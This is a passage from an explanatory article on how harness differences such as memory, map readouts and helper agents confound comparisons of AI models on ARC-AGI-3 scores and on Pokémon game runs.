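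The main results page undoes some of this good work by giving one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. The scores listed for Gemini 4 Argon (97.46%) and GPT-6.2 (100%) match their adapter scores. The same column lists 30.16% for Opus 5 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6, both from July, before the foundation introduced the adapter. A reader may therefore credit the whole jump from 30% to nearly 100% between July and September to better models. With the Standard harness throughout, the best score rose from 30.2% for Opus 5 to 62.7% for Astra and then to 81.2% for Fable 5.2, which is still very fast progress but a smaller gain.

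The Kaggle contest for outside teams has its own conditions and belongs in neither column. The entry that Frieder describes ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card, with no internet access and nine hours to finish. It kept notes in files that remained after the context window filled up, so it too relied on a harness with lasting memory.

### Pokémon with and without a map

The same problem arises with Pokémon, under less controlled conditions. In the original role-playing games for Nintendo's Game Boy, the player crosses a region, wins eight badges by beating gym leaders, and then defeats a group of champions, which takes a person a few dozen hours. Developers and hobbyists began streaming language models playing these games in 2025, and viewers compared the models' progress.

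Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges in Pokémon Red over tens of thousands of interactions. Its harness supplied screenshots, a simple memory, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. Three months later, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game, in a harness by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. That run took 813 hours, according to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, and a second run took 406.5 hours.

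Gemini had much more help. Zhang's harness read the console's memory directly and turned it into text, because the model had trouble with the raw picture. The harness also drew a map that filled in as the player explored and recorded the terrain of each square. Two more copies of Gemini, with special instructions, planned routes and solved the boulder puzzles near the end of the game.

Much of the difficulty of Pokémon for a language model is seeing where the walls are and remembering where it has been, and Zhang's harness did much of both for Gemini. Claude's three badges and Gemini's completed game are therefore not a fair comparison of the two models. Gemini's two runs aren't directly comparable either, because Zhang kept changing the harness during the first and left it fixed for the second. The halved time reflects his improvements as well as the absence of interruptions. The two projects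 also used different units, with Anthropic counting interactions and Google counting hours, which depend partly on how quickly the servers respond.

Anthropic's comparison of its own models is more informative. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never got out of the house where the game begins, while the newer model won three badges. If both had the same aids, as Anthropic's account implies, most of that difference comes from the model.

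By 2026, some of the aids had become unnecessary. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a later remake of Red, with a "vision-only" harness on the GPT_Plays_Pokemon stream. A model that finishes the game from the picture alone must find walls and doors itself, so this is stronger evidence of skill than a win with a readout of the console's memory. OpenAI gives no number of steps or hours, so Sol's speed can't be compared with Gemini's. "Vision-only" describes only what the model sees, so two vision-only harnesses could still differ in how they store notes or summarise earlier play, the features that tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

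Karten's team, which includes Zhang, instead let the model build its own aids. Continual Harness started Pokémon Red and Emerald with no stored knowledge and no ready-made tools. According to Karten, it reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a handmade harness, though his account includes no step counts. Comparing models this way would be fairer to them, because a map the model drew itself would count as part of its play.
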